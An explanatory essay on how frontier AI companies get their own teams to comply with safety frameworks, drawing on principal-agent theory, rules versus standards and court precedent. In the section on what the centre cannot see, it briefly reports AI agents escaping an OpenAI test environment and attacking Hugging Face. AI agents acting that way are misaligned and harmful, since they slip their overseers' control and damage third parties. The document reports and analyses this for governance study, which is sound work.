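# How an AI developer gets its own teams to follow its safety policies

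## Who sets safety rules in an AI company, and who must follow them

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, usually called frontier models, write policies on how they will test those models, protect them from theft and decide whether to release them. A few senior people write the policy, but researchers, engineers and product managers have to carry it out. Most of them did not help write it and have other work to finish. The policy's effect depends largely on what they do day to day.

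A central authority is a body that sets rules for others to carry out, such as a company's leadership, an appeal court or a regulator. The teams, departments or agencies expected to carry them out are subordinate units. Economists, political scientists and management researchers were studying how central authorities get subordinate units to follow their rules, and how they fail to, long before large language models existed.

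### The people on each side

In an AI company, a board of directors oversees the executives, who run the company. Someone close to the executives keeps the safety policy up to date and decides what it means when that is unclear.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives much of the responsibility for its safety rules to one person. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, oversees its implementation and resourcing, and approves decisions to develop or deploy models. The officer and the chief executive together make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board approves changes to the policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that can appoint board members. Teams know whom to ask about the policy, but the arrangement depends heavily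 on the officer's judgement and standing with the chief executive.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, assigns oversight of its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), to a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company. The group approves the company's accounts of how a model could contribute to severe harm, decides whether the policy covers a model when that is unclear, and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees leadership's decisions.

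Other companies divide this authority differently. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, collected the relevant passages from twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). At Cohere, which sells models to businesses, the chief executive has delegated to the chief scientist the final decision on whether a product is safe enough. At Amazon, the team that runs the tests must report a dangerous result to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice-president in charge of developing the model, who presumably also has an interest in releasing it.

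Several kinds of teams must follow the rules. Training teams run the computations that produce a model, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) commits the company to running frontier training without live internet access. Evaluation teams measure what the model can do. Security teams guard its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. Product teams turn the model into something customers can use, and they can trigger a safety obligation without meaning to. Under the Preparedness Framework, letting customers fine-tune an existing model (train it further on their own data) can count as a new deployment that needs fresh assessment.

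Executives approve the safety rules and set the release dates that make those rules inconvenient, so a team may receive conflicting orders from the same person. Executives must also follow some of the rules themselves. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends controls strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from bypassing its internal usage policy.

### What a frontier safety framework is

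The central document is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its first framework that September. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one.

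A typical framework names a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons or automated cyberattacks, and sets capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before the danger became serious. It also lists the tests, security measures and safeguards for each threshold. The contents vary from one framework to another. All twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* contain some provision for accountability, but only nine give conditions for stopping a release and eight give conditions for stopping development.

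These documents began as voluntary promises, and Anthropic still describes its own as voluntary, but the law now requires parts of them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to assign responsibility for risk at every level, from the board to operational teams.

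In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets the Californian and European requirements and makes a separate legal entity responsible for each. The older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for the most serious risks, according to the announcement (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, while the risks in the *Frontier Governance Framework* include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI's engineers therefore work under two overlapping policies with different thresholds, and someone has to tell them which one applies to a given task.

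Not every statement in a framework is binding. Anthropic describes the targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a companion document, as public goals on which it will grade itself rather than hard commitments, so a team that misses one has not broken a rule.

### From a published sentence to a team's task

OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The promise is too general for anyone to follow directly, so several groups have to turn it into specific tasks, and OpenAI sets out most of the steps.

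Someone first decides whether the framework covers the model. The evaluation team then builds or borrows automated tests, each with an indicative threshold, a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached the danger level. To find out what a determined attacker could extract, the team prepares a version of the model that almost never refuses a request. It runs this version at the highest settings and with the best available scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. The team reports the scores, and anything that affects how to interpret them, to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report.

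The advisory group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper study. If the model has crossed it, staff identify how harm could occur, match safeguards to each possibility, and decide how to measure whether the safeguards work. The group then receives a Safeguards Report and makes a recommendation to the leadership. Individual engineers receive specific instructions for carrying out the company's commitment, such as running a particular set of tests on a particular version of the model by a set date.

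OpenAI used this process in the summer of 2026 to assess a forthcoming model called Astra. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber capability, the level above High. The company based this conclusion on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified the model as Critical on 1 September, the first time the company had placed a model at that level. Both times, the executives relied on what evaluators had managed to get the model to do by the date of the announcement.

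### Compliance and safety

Compliance means doing what a rule requires. It does not mean being safe, because a team can follow a bad rule faithfully.

Anthropic's early safety policy called for a comprehensive assessment of a model after every three months of accumulated improvements. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months, explaining in its change log that the shorter one had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of more thorough tests and better methods. By this account, the teams' compliance with the rule made their testing worse. Anthropic gave no figures and had an obvious interest in a lighter schedule, so its account is weaker evidence than a measurement would be. The explanation is still plausible, because it is easy to check whether a test was done on time but hard to check how thorough it was.

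A rule can also permit more risk than its readers expect. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI must announce it, and its safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's. A team that applied the lower safeguards under this clause would fully comply with the policy. Californian law has the same gap. It requires a developer to follow the framework it has written and lists the subjects the framework must cover, but a developer can reduce its obligations by promising less on those subjects.

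Compliance still matters, partly because a company cannot learn much from a rule that its teams follow unevenly. If half the staff ignored a procedure before an accident, nobody can tell whether the procedure was any good.

### What the centre cannot see

Economists call the general difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal delegates work to an agent whose interests differ somewhat from the principal's and who knows more about the work. (Here an agent is a person or a team, not an AI agent.) The principal may lack facts that the agent knows (hidden information) and may be unable to observe what the agent does or how hard the agent tries (hidden action).

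A capability test can involve both hidden information and hidden action. Suppose an indicative threshold is 60 per cent of tasks solved, and an evaluation team has a week to test a model. With the team's existing scaffolding, the model solves 45 per cent. Two more weeks of work on the tools would raise that to 65. The team accurately reports 45, but the executive who reads the report cannot tell whether the model is weak or the test is. The team knows that its tools were out of date (hidden information), and only the team knows how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities (hidden action). If the team's managers also want the model released by the end of the month, nobody has much reason to ask for the extra two weeks.

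OpenAI partly acknowledges this by treating any single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also asks for noteworthy observations alongside the scores, which helps, but the team still decides what is noteworthy.

The problem repeats at each level, because the executive is the team's principal but also the board's agent, and the board sees even less of the test. Sometimes nobody in the company has the information. In July 2026, AI agents, models that act on their own over many steps, broke out of an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If that is right, better reporting from teams to executives would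 not have been enough, because the teams had not noticed the loss of control.

### Why people do not comply

Herbert Kaufman, an American political scientist, studied how the heads of federal bureaus find out what their subordinates are doing. In *Administrative Feedback* (1973), he argued that subordinates fail to comply because they do not know what their superiors want, cannot do it, or do not want to. The principal-agent problem focuses on conflicts of interest, which are involved only in the third reason, so even a perfectly loyal team can fail to comply for either of the first two.

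People who break a safety rule because they don't know about it need information. For example, a product manager who turns on fine-tuning for an old model may not know that this can trigger a new assessment. Threatening that manager achieves little. Clearer wording would help, as would a reminder at the moment of decision or a person with authority to answer questions. Anthropic gives this duty, among others, to its Responsible Scaling Officer.

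When a team is unable to follow a safety rule, it needs more staff, time or tools, or a different rule. Anthropic's early testing method included a sixfold safety buffer between current models and a dangerous threshold. The company later dropped the fixed figure, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. More discipline would not have solved that problem. The more common problem is a lack of people, such as a security team with four engineers when the policy needs ten.

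If teams are unwilling to follow a safety rule, the developer needs to inspect their work, use penalties and rewards, or persuade them that the rule is worth following. Anthropic acknowledges the source of this unwillingness, writing that work on its safety roadmap requires sacrifices from several parts of the business and can conflict with immediate commercial priorities.

Misjudging why a team isn't following a rule does harm. Penalizing a team that lacks the means to comply teaches it to hide its failures, and giving more training to a team that already understands the rule wastes its time. Executives also have trouble telling the causes apart, because an unwilling team has reason to claim that the instructions were unclear or the deadline was impossible. They can use Kaufman's scheme to decide which questions to ask, but they still need a way to check the answers.

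### What the evidence can support

Most of what outsiders know about compliance inside AI companies comes from the companies, and even basic facts can be in dispute. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

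OpenAI announced in November 2026 that staff from four outside organisations would work as embedded assessors. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Conversations with employees and internal messages would show an assessor whether a team had misunderstood a rule, lacked the means to follow it or decided to ignore it.

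Court cases may eventually reveal more, since litigation can force a company to hand over documents. The allegations in California's complaint are still untested. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

Much of the quantitative evidence on compliance therefore comes from courts, public agencies and firms in other industries, where researchers can count reversed judgments, failed inspections or injuries. It is good evidence about how people respond to instructions, but an effect found there is more likely to have the same direction in an AI company than the same size.

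An appeal court generally cannot dismiss a trial judge who resists it, or cut that judge's pay, and many civil servants have similar protection. An AI company can reassign a team within a day, but researchers with scarce skills can leave for a competitor. Rules in courts and agencies often stay the same for years, so people have time to learn them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of its own policy.

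AI companies also have less evidence of whether their safety rules work. A hospital that enforces hand-washing can track its infection rate, but a frontier safety framework exists mainly to prevent disasters that have not yet happened, so a company learns little about its rules from years without one. AI models now do part of the work inside these companies, too. OpenAI reports that its employees use models for practical tasks and that it monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools. Studies of judges and inspectors offer little guidance on how to make AI models follow rules.

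## How clear and how narrow a rule should be

One of Kaufman's three reasons for non-compliance is that subordinates don't know what their superiors want. This looks the easiest of the three to fix, because a central authority can always rewrite its instructions, but wording that helps in one way often hurts in another. Suppose a company wants its teams to send risky changes to a model for safety review. It could set a rule, which fixes in advance what people must do, by telling them to send any model trained with more than four times the computing power of the last one reviewed. Or it could set a standard, which states an aim and leaves its application to judgement, by telling them to send any change that might seriously increase the risk of severe harm.

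### Rules and standards

The people who write a rule work out most of what it requires in particular cases before anyone acts. A standard leaves that work to each team when a case comes up, and to whoever later judges the team's conduct. Kaplow (1992) argued in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and enforce. He added that when people can cheaply find out how a rule applies to what they are about to do, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose meaning is settled only after they act.

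Whether a precise rule is worth writing then depends a lot on how often people will use it. Suppose the rule takes a company 180 hours longer to write than a standard, and saves two hours of discussion each time a team checks a change against it. The company recovers the extra drafting time after 90 changes. A company that makes 90 such changes a month should therefore write the rule, but one that makes ten a year probably should not, particularly if it revises its policy every few months, as Anthropic did in 2026, because each revision means redoing some of the drafting.

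In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), the law professor Colin Diver showed that no wording of a rule does well on all three of the qualities he wanted. These were transparency (the words have a meaning that everyone concerned accepts), accessibility (people can apply the rule to a real situation without excessive effort) and congruence (the rule produces the behaviour its author wanted).

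His example was the retirement of airline pilots. Suppose pilots should stop flying when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. One rule could bar anyone past their sixtieth birthday. This is easy to understand, but it grounds many safe pilots and may let some dangerous younger ones keep flying. A second rule could bar any pilot who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident. This seems to match the aim, but people will disagree widely about what is unreasonable. A third could use tables listing every disqualifying combination of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on. The tables may separate safe pilots from unsafe ones quite accurately, but they are hard to use.

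Fixing one version of the rule tends to introduce the faults of another. Exempting healthy people over sixty makes the age limit vague, while exempting those who can run five miles in 40 minutes keeps it clear but has little to do with flying. Adding a list of relevant factors to the "unreasonable risk" version helps only slightly unless the list also gives each factor a weight, which makes the rule more like the tables. Frontier safety frameworks have the same problem. A promise to reduce risk "sufficiently" is as open to argument as "unreasonable risk", while a threshold in computing power, like an age limit, is easy to check but only loosely connected to danger.

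Diver expected the right balance to vary with the subject. Clear rules suit harmful acts that are easy to conceal and large caseloads, where every dispute costs money. Flexible or intricate wording suits decisions in which a misclassification has serious consequences. He also expected rule-making bodies with many members to favour vague wording, because people who disagree about the answer can often still agree on a phrase. A company whose executives, research leaders and board members all have a say in its safety policy should expect the same tendency.

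Diver thought that organisations generally need less precision in instructions to their own staff than in rules for the public, because staff share training and habits and supervisors can watch them. He made an exception for inspectors, who mostly work at remote locations where close supervision is impractical and have to rely on written guidance instead. An AI company employs people in both positions. A few evaluators who helped to design a test may need only a sentence about when to run it, but a product engineer who comes across the safety policy once a year needs something closer to a checklist.

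### Clear but broad, narrow but unclear

A rule is clear if different readers agree on whether an act complies with it, and narrow if it covers few cases. People often confuse the two and call both "precise", partly because the easiest way to make a rule clear is to limit it to cases that nobody disputes.

A rule can be clear without being narrow. In October 2024, Anthropic described a non-binding plan to require its security team to review infrastructure changes (Anthropic, 2026). That requirement covers a great many changes, but engineers would seldom disagree about whether the security team had reviewed a particular one.

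Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, by contrast, is narrow, covering a single, very advanced capability, and has been persistently unclear. Version 3.0 of the company's policy, in February 2026, described AI that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers, which can differ because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. Version 3.1, in April, adopted the first meaning.

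In July, Anthropic changed the threshold again in version 3.4. Under the new version, a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress stays level or slows, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. The policy now includes a numerical example. If the effective scale of AI training grows ninefold in a normal year, it would grow about 81-fold (nine times nine) in a year at double the rate. Anthropic still concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

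When nobody can apply a threshold with confidence, a developer can use a cruder trigger and accept some unnecessary work. Before version 3.0, Anthropic's policy required the company to write a detailed case about the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own if that model crossed an earlier threshold for AI research. In February 2026 the company still believed that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell short of that threshold, but it found the judgement increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would have liked. Anthropic therefore committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It is far easier to tell whether a model clearly outperforms a named predecessor than whether it could automate research.

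A rule can be clear and narrow without being sensible. Diver's example was a ban on pilots whose surnames end in a vowel, which anyone could apply even though there is no good reason for it.

### What makes people follow a rule

Courts are a good place to study how clarity affects compliance, because a higher court writes down its instructions and other courts publicly follow them or fail to. Black, Owens and colleagues (2016) argue in *A theory* that the US Supreme Court can improve compliance by writing clear opinions, and they contrast two appeal court cases from 1981. In one, the Fifth Circuit considered a publicly funded anti-poverty agency's ban on non-citizens serving on its board. The three judges almost certainly disliked the ban but upheld it, writing that "when the Supreme Court speaks clearly, we are bound to obey."

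The other case concerned a forty-year prison sentence for possessing nine ounces of marijuana. The Fourth Circuit held the sentence unconstitutional. The Supreme Court set that decision aside and told the Fourth Circuit to reconsider, but it quickly reached the same result. An order to reconsider is less explicit than a ruling on the point, so the case fits the theory. It also fits the simpler explanation that the judges understood what the Supreme Court wanted and disagreed with it. Two cases chosen as illustrations cannot show how much of the difference between them was due to clarity, or how often clarity makes a difference.

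Research on public employees looks at a wider range of features. Public administration scholar Leisha DeHart-Davis uses the term "green tape" for rules that work, in contrast to red tape. Her theory names five features: the rule is in writing, its requirements logically serve its purpose, managers apply it consistently, it imposes no more control than it needs to, and people understand its purpose. *Green Tape and Public Employee Rule Abidance* (DeHart-Davis, 2009) tested the theory with a mail survey of employees in four cities in one Midwestern state. Employees who saw four of the five features in their workplace rules also reported following rules more.

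A survey of this kind cannot show what causes what, because someone who likes rules may both obey them and describe them favorably. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning the rule at random. *Formalization and Consistency Heighten Organizational Rule Following* (Borry, DeHart-Davis and colleagues, 2018) reports two such experiments. In each, participants imagined they were supervisors and that a workplace rule required them to suspend an employee for repeated unexcused absence or lateness. They then chose whether to follow the rule.

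In an experiment with 74 public administration students, 68 per cent said they would follow a rule when the scenario described it as written, and 36 per cent when it was unwritten. A second experiment, with 150 public works managers, also varied whether the organisation applied the rule consistently.

| The rule in the scenario | Managers who said they would follow it |
|---|---|
| Unwritten, applied inconsistently | 34% |
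| Unwritten, applied consistently | 66% |
| Written, applied inconsistently | 81% |
| Written, applied consistently | 97% |

These differences are large, but they come from what people said they would do in an imaginary office, where suspending somebody has no real consequences. The link was much weaker in the researchers' third study, a survey of two local government organisations with 713 usable responses. Each step up a three-step scale of how many workplace rules were written was associated with attitudes to rule-following about a third of a point better on a twelve-point scale. The statistical models explained less than a tenth of the variation between employees. Consistent enforcement was associated with better attitudes only where many or all of the rules were written, perhaps because staff cannot easily tell whether managers are applying an unwritten rule evenly.

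The experiments also provide less evidence about clarity than they first appear to, because the demand on the supervisor was the same in every version. Only its written form and the organisation's record of applying it changed. A company could write down a very vague standard and still get whatever benefit comes from having it in writing. Writing a rule down may indirectly improve its wording, though. *Written Versus Unwritten Rules* (DeHart-Davis, Chen and Little, 2013) found support in two datasets for the idea that written rules are more logically designed and better complied with. In the UNC School of Government's *Green Tape in Organizations*, which draws on more than 200 interviews and surveys of over 2,000 people, DeHart-Davis explains this by suggesting that an idea can seem brilliant until it is on paper, where its author and other people can see what is wrong with it.

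Although an AI company's safety policy is in writing, the instructions its teams use from day to day may not be. If an evaluation lead says in a meeting that small updates do not need the full set of tests, the team has an unwritten rule about the policy's most important question, and new staff may hear a slightly different version of it.

### What a precise rule exposes

Anthropic's first policy, in force from September 2023, contained some unusually exact requirements. In October 2024 the company published a review of how well it had met them, and Anthropic listed four shortfalls:

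- The most recent evaluations finished three days after the policy's three-month interval had run out.
- Teams had replaced the policy's placeholder tests of autonomy with ones they thought better, although on one reading of an ambiguous passage they should have updated the policy too.
- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step.
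- Evaluators had not explicitly designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy mentioned.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and said that the extra three days had allowed better testing. The company was assessing its own conduct, but its published assessment still gave the policy's critics more information than they could have got under a vaguer policy. If the policy had asked for "timely" evaluations, a three-day delay would not have mattered, and there would have been nothing to report about timing in the review.

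Precise rules expose violations that vague ones hide, but they are not as good at exposing the serious ones. The delay is the least troubling item on the list and the easiest to establish, because it only requires checking dates. Weak testing technique matters more because it can make a dangerous model look safe, but it is harder to establish. How hard a team should try is a question of degree, and only someone who knows the field would notice what is missing. The autonomy tests fall between the two. The passage was ambiguous, so nobody could say for certain whether replacing the tests broke the policy.

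This makes the number of admitted violations a poor way to compare companies. A developer with exact commitments and an honest review will look worse than one that has only promised to act responsibly. Another advantage of a precise rule is that a junior employee can use it. It is much easier to tell a manager that the tests are three days late than that they are not good enough.

Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months and defined it more clearly. The clearer definition makes it easier to judge whether the company has complied, but the longer interval also makes the rule easier to meet. Evaluations that ran three days late under the old policy would have been nearly three months early under the new one. Anthropic's case for the change would be more convincing if it had also set an equally checkable requirement for how thorough the evaluations must be.

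The company concluded from the exercise that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed a better process for tracking compliance. It is hard to do both, because a policy that leaves more to judgement has fewer specific requirements to track.

### From fixed levels to argued cases

The company mostly chose flexibility. Version 2.0, published alongside the review, dropped the evaluations specified in advance and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each danger threshold. The company explained that the most accurate tests were changing too often for its board to approve them beforehand. The new version also described required safeguards by the result they should achieve and gave less detail about the safeguards themselves.

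The February 2026 rewrite went further. Earlier versions defined AI Safety Levels, each with a list of required controls, but for future models, versions 3.0 to 3.4 describe the argument a developer should be able to make. At the threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons, for example, the developer should have a strong argument that its models will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had found lists of controls "overly rigid" for capabilities that do not exist yet. It acknowledges a drawback of relying on arguments, that people differ a good deal over what counts as good risk assessment, and would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate. For now these are recommendations to the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet such a standard regardless of what its competitors do.

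Much of the policy remains exact. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its current models, every three to six months. The report must describe the situation as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report.

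The policy's exact requirements cover dates, documents and recipients, while whether a model is safe enough is a matter of argument. The policy provides for a third party to review compliance about once a year, but limits that review to procedure. A reviewer could confirm that a report came out on time and reached the right people without judging whether its reasoning was sound. External review of the reasoning is required only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it.

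Two provisions show how a policy can impose some discipline without a fixed list. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep to it or track and report noteworthy departures, so a team can adapt the safeguard but the company cannot quietly abandon it. Missing information is also judged by a standard, which is whether a reasonable outside safety researcher would think the omission important. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each decide that a report has such an omission, which makes the vague wording harder to explain away.

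### Narrowing from below

Subordinates can reduce how much a rule covers by reading it narrowly. The legal scholar Richard Re named this "narrowing from below" and explains it in SCOTUSblog's *When lower courts don't follow Supreme Court precedent* (2016). A lower court narrows a Supreme Court decision when it reads the decision to cover less than the best available reading would. The court finds that the decision does not apply to the case at hand, without claiming that the decision is wrong or that it has the power to overrule it.

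Re thinks this is often legitimate when the higher court has been unclear, and generally illegitimate when it has been clear. An ambiguous ruling in effect delegates to lower courts, which can adjust the rule using knowledge the higher court lacks. The adjustment also harms fewer people, because those affected usually know not to rely on an uncertain reading. A higher court that dislikes the practice can write clearer rules or step in and correct the outliers.

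He also argues that a higher court can learn from lower courts that narrow its precedents. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled in fairly categorical terms that police could search anyone they lawfully arrested. Decades later, when people carried smartphones that held much of their private lives, several lower courts read the decision as not covering phones, although its wording arguably did. When the Supreme Court took up the question in 2014, it sided with them and criticised courts that had applied the 1973 decision mechanically. The lower courts' earlier rulings had shown the justices what an exception would look like.

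The case against narrowing is that it lets subordinates undo a decision they dislike. After the Supreme Court held in *Boumediene v. Bush* that foreign prisoners at Guantanamo Bay could challenge their detention, most of the later cases went to a single appeal court in Washington. Several of its judges openly criticised the decision while reading it narrowly, and one law professor concluded that the court had effectively overruled it. Narrowing also leads to similar people being treated differently, because courts read the same decision in different ways. Re allows that whether the Washington court acted wrongly depends on what a lower court is for. If a lower court should predict what the Supreme Court would want, the Supreme Court's failure to intervene counts in the Washington court's favour, but if it should accept the Supreme Court's decisions even when they are mistaken, the Washington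 court was out of line.

The case for reading a rule narrowly is weaker inside a company than in the courts. Suppose a policy requires review of every "new deployment", and a team connecting a model to an internal coding tool decides that internal tools are not deployments. A court would have to publish its reasons for such a reading, and the losing side could appeal. The team doesn't have to write anything down, and there is no losing side to appeal, so the central authority may never hear about the reading or learn from it. The team also gains more from its reading than a judge usually does, because skipping the review lets it finish sooner.

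The remedy is to make teams record and submit the interpretations they rely on. Anthropic's autonomy tests are a partial example. Teams ran tests they thought were better, the review revealed the ambiguity in the policy, and the company rewrote the passage. It also said it would try to clear up such ambiguities in advance. If the teams had asked first, the company could have learned of the ambiguity without any doubt over whether anyone had broken the policy.

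Informal hints from superiors can also affect how people apply a rule. Re describes how lower courts look for "signals" from the Supreme Court, such as a remark at oral argument or a decision not to hear a case. He thinks they should generally follow only signals that a majority of the justices sent deliberately. Company staff read signals too. A head of product who complains that safety reviews are slowing everyone down has not changed the policy, but a team with a borderline case may take the remark as permission. Written interpretations from the person in charge of the policy partly protect against this, provided that teams know an executive's complaint does not count as one.

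A central authority can also narrow its own rules openly. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. The company gave its reasons in the change log, where outsiders can read and dispute them. One was that the biological threats in question depended on many people using unguarded models, and a stolen copy was less likely to lead to that than a technique for defeating the safeguards.

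### A worked comparison

A clear, narrow rule can get more dangerous changes reviewed than a broad standard, even though it covers fewer of them, if teams apply it more reliably. As an invented example, suppose that teams make 20 model changes in a year that are dangerous enough to need review. A narrow rule covers 14 of them, and teams apply it correctly 95 per cent of the time, so 13.3 changes get a review on average. A broad standard covers all 20, but teams recognise only half of them as dangerous, so ten get a review.

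The rule catches more dangerous changes than the standard, even though it doesn't cover six of them. The standard would catch more if teams recognised over 66.5 per cent of the 20 dangerous changes, or 13.3 of them. The company should find out whether better training can achieve that before it replaces the rule.

The answer depends on how much harm the changes that the rule leaves out would do. Suppose that each of the six uncovered changes would do three times as much harm as each of the other dangerous changes. If each of the others counts as one unit of harm, the total is 32 units, of which the rule catches 13.3 and the standard, at 50 per cent recognition, catches 16. The standard now needs to recognise only about 42 per cent to match the rule. This case is a realistic worry in AI, because people writing a rule can describe dangers they have already seen much more easily than those that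 a new capability will bring.

How teams respond to the rule can also affect the result. If they redesign four of the 14 covered changes to fall just outside the rule, without making them any safer, the rule covers ten and catches 9.5, fewer than the ten that the standard catches.

A company can keep the rule for the 14 changes it can describe and add a standard for everything else. If teams still recognise half of the remaining six, 16.3 of the 20 get a review. The standard alone would match that only if teams recognised 81.5 per cent of all 20. Staff may, however, treat the list as complete and stop thinking about changes that are not on it. Even if that cut recognition of the six to one in six, the combination would catch 14.3, slightly more than the rule alone. It would do worse than the rule alone only if adding the standard made teams less careful with the rule.

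None of this accounts for the time spent reviewing harmless changes. If nervous teams apply a standard to everything, it may cover every dangerous change but also send reviewers so many changes that they spend only a few minutes on each.

### Work just outside the limits

People can see where any clear limit lies and stay just inside it. Taxpayers have long arranged their affairs to fall on the favourable side of simple tax rules, sometimes at great expense, and an AI team can do the same for less. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training scale that accounts for better algorithms. A team in a hurry could avoid the assessment by stopping at a 3.9-fold increase. Nothing suggests that any team did, but the policy gave a team just below the threshold no reason to act differently from one far below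 it.

Teams are most likely to avoid a rule this way when they can change the form of their work without giving up what they want. If the rule counts each update separately, a team can easily split one large update into three small ones. Internet access during training is harder to disguise, and doing without it may set a project back a great deal. The temptation also grows with the length of the review. A team is unlikely to redesign a project to avoid an afternoon of paperwork, but it may do so to avoid six weeks of testing before a launch.

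Rules triggered by computing power, elapsed time or a model's name use stand-ins for danger, and a team can change these without changing the danger. A trigger tied more closely to the harm is harder to avoid but usually harder to measure. Rule writers who have to use a stand-in can set the limit well below the point of concern, so that work just under the limit is still reasonably safe. Anthropic's early sixfold buffer is an example.

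Standards allow another sort of manoeuvring. If a team need only take "reasonable" precautions, what counts as reasonable depends partly on how burdensome they are, which the team knows better than the central authority does. The team can exaggerate the burden and take weaker precautions. If a rule sets a three-month interval, the team can't extend it this way unless somebody agrees to change the rule.

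### When a standard backed by review does better

A standard needs someone to apply it other than the team that wants to proceed. Otherwise, the team decides based on its own view of the risk, and the standard depends on the team's good intentions.

If the reviewer is competent, a standard works best for decisions that are rare and varied and where mistakes are serious. Diver observed that agencies write looser criteria for granting licences than for forbidding particular acts, because a licence depends on a prediction about a complicated future. Releasing a new frontier model is a decision of this kind. A company does it only a few times a year, so the reviewer can spend days on each release. No two models pose quite the same risks, and a checklist written for the previous model may not cover what is new about the next.

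A specific rule suits access to a model's weights better than a general standard does. Staff may ask for access many times a week, the requests are similar, and an improper one is easy to hide among the rest. Anthropic's October 2024 plans included approval by more than one person, a hardware key and a written justification for each request. A standard that only told engineers to use the weights responsibly would save nobody any effort and would make misuse harder to prove.

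Reviewers also need to record their reasons where other teams can find them, because a yes or no alone leaves a vague standard just as vague. If the officer in charge of a policy decides that a certain type of fine-tuning needs a new assessment and explains why, the next team does not have to guess. After enough similar decisions, the company will know which cases a rule has to cover and can write one.

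A reviewer still sees only the changes that teams send. To learn how often teams fail to recognise a dangerous change, a company might check a sample of the unsent ones, but dangerous changes are rare and a sample can easily miss them. If teams leave 990 of a year's 1,000 changes unsent, and ten of those 990 are dangerous, a random sample of 100 unsent changes will include about one dangerous change on average.

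Diver suggested a more direct method, which is to ask people to apply the rule to invented cases, although he warned that its measures would be expensive and imperfect. Agreement among their answers measures how clear the rule is, agreement with the rule-writer's intended answers measures how well the wording serves its purpose, and the time they take measures how hard the rule is to use. Before adopting a policy, an AI company could test it on its engineers with twenty descriptions of model changes, and learn within a day or so whether they recognised the cases it covers closer to 50 or 80 per cent of the time.

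## What repeating a rule does, and what is lost as it passes down

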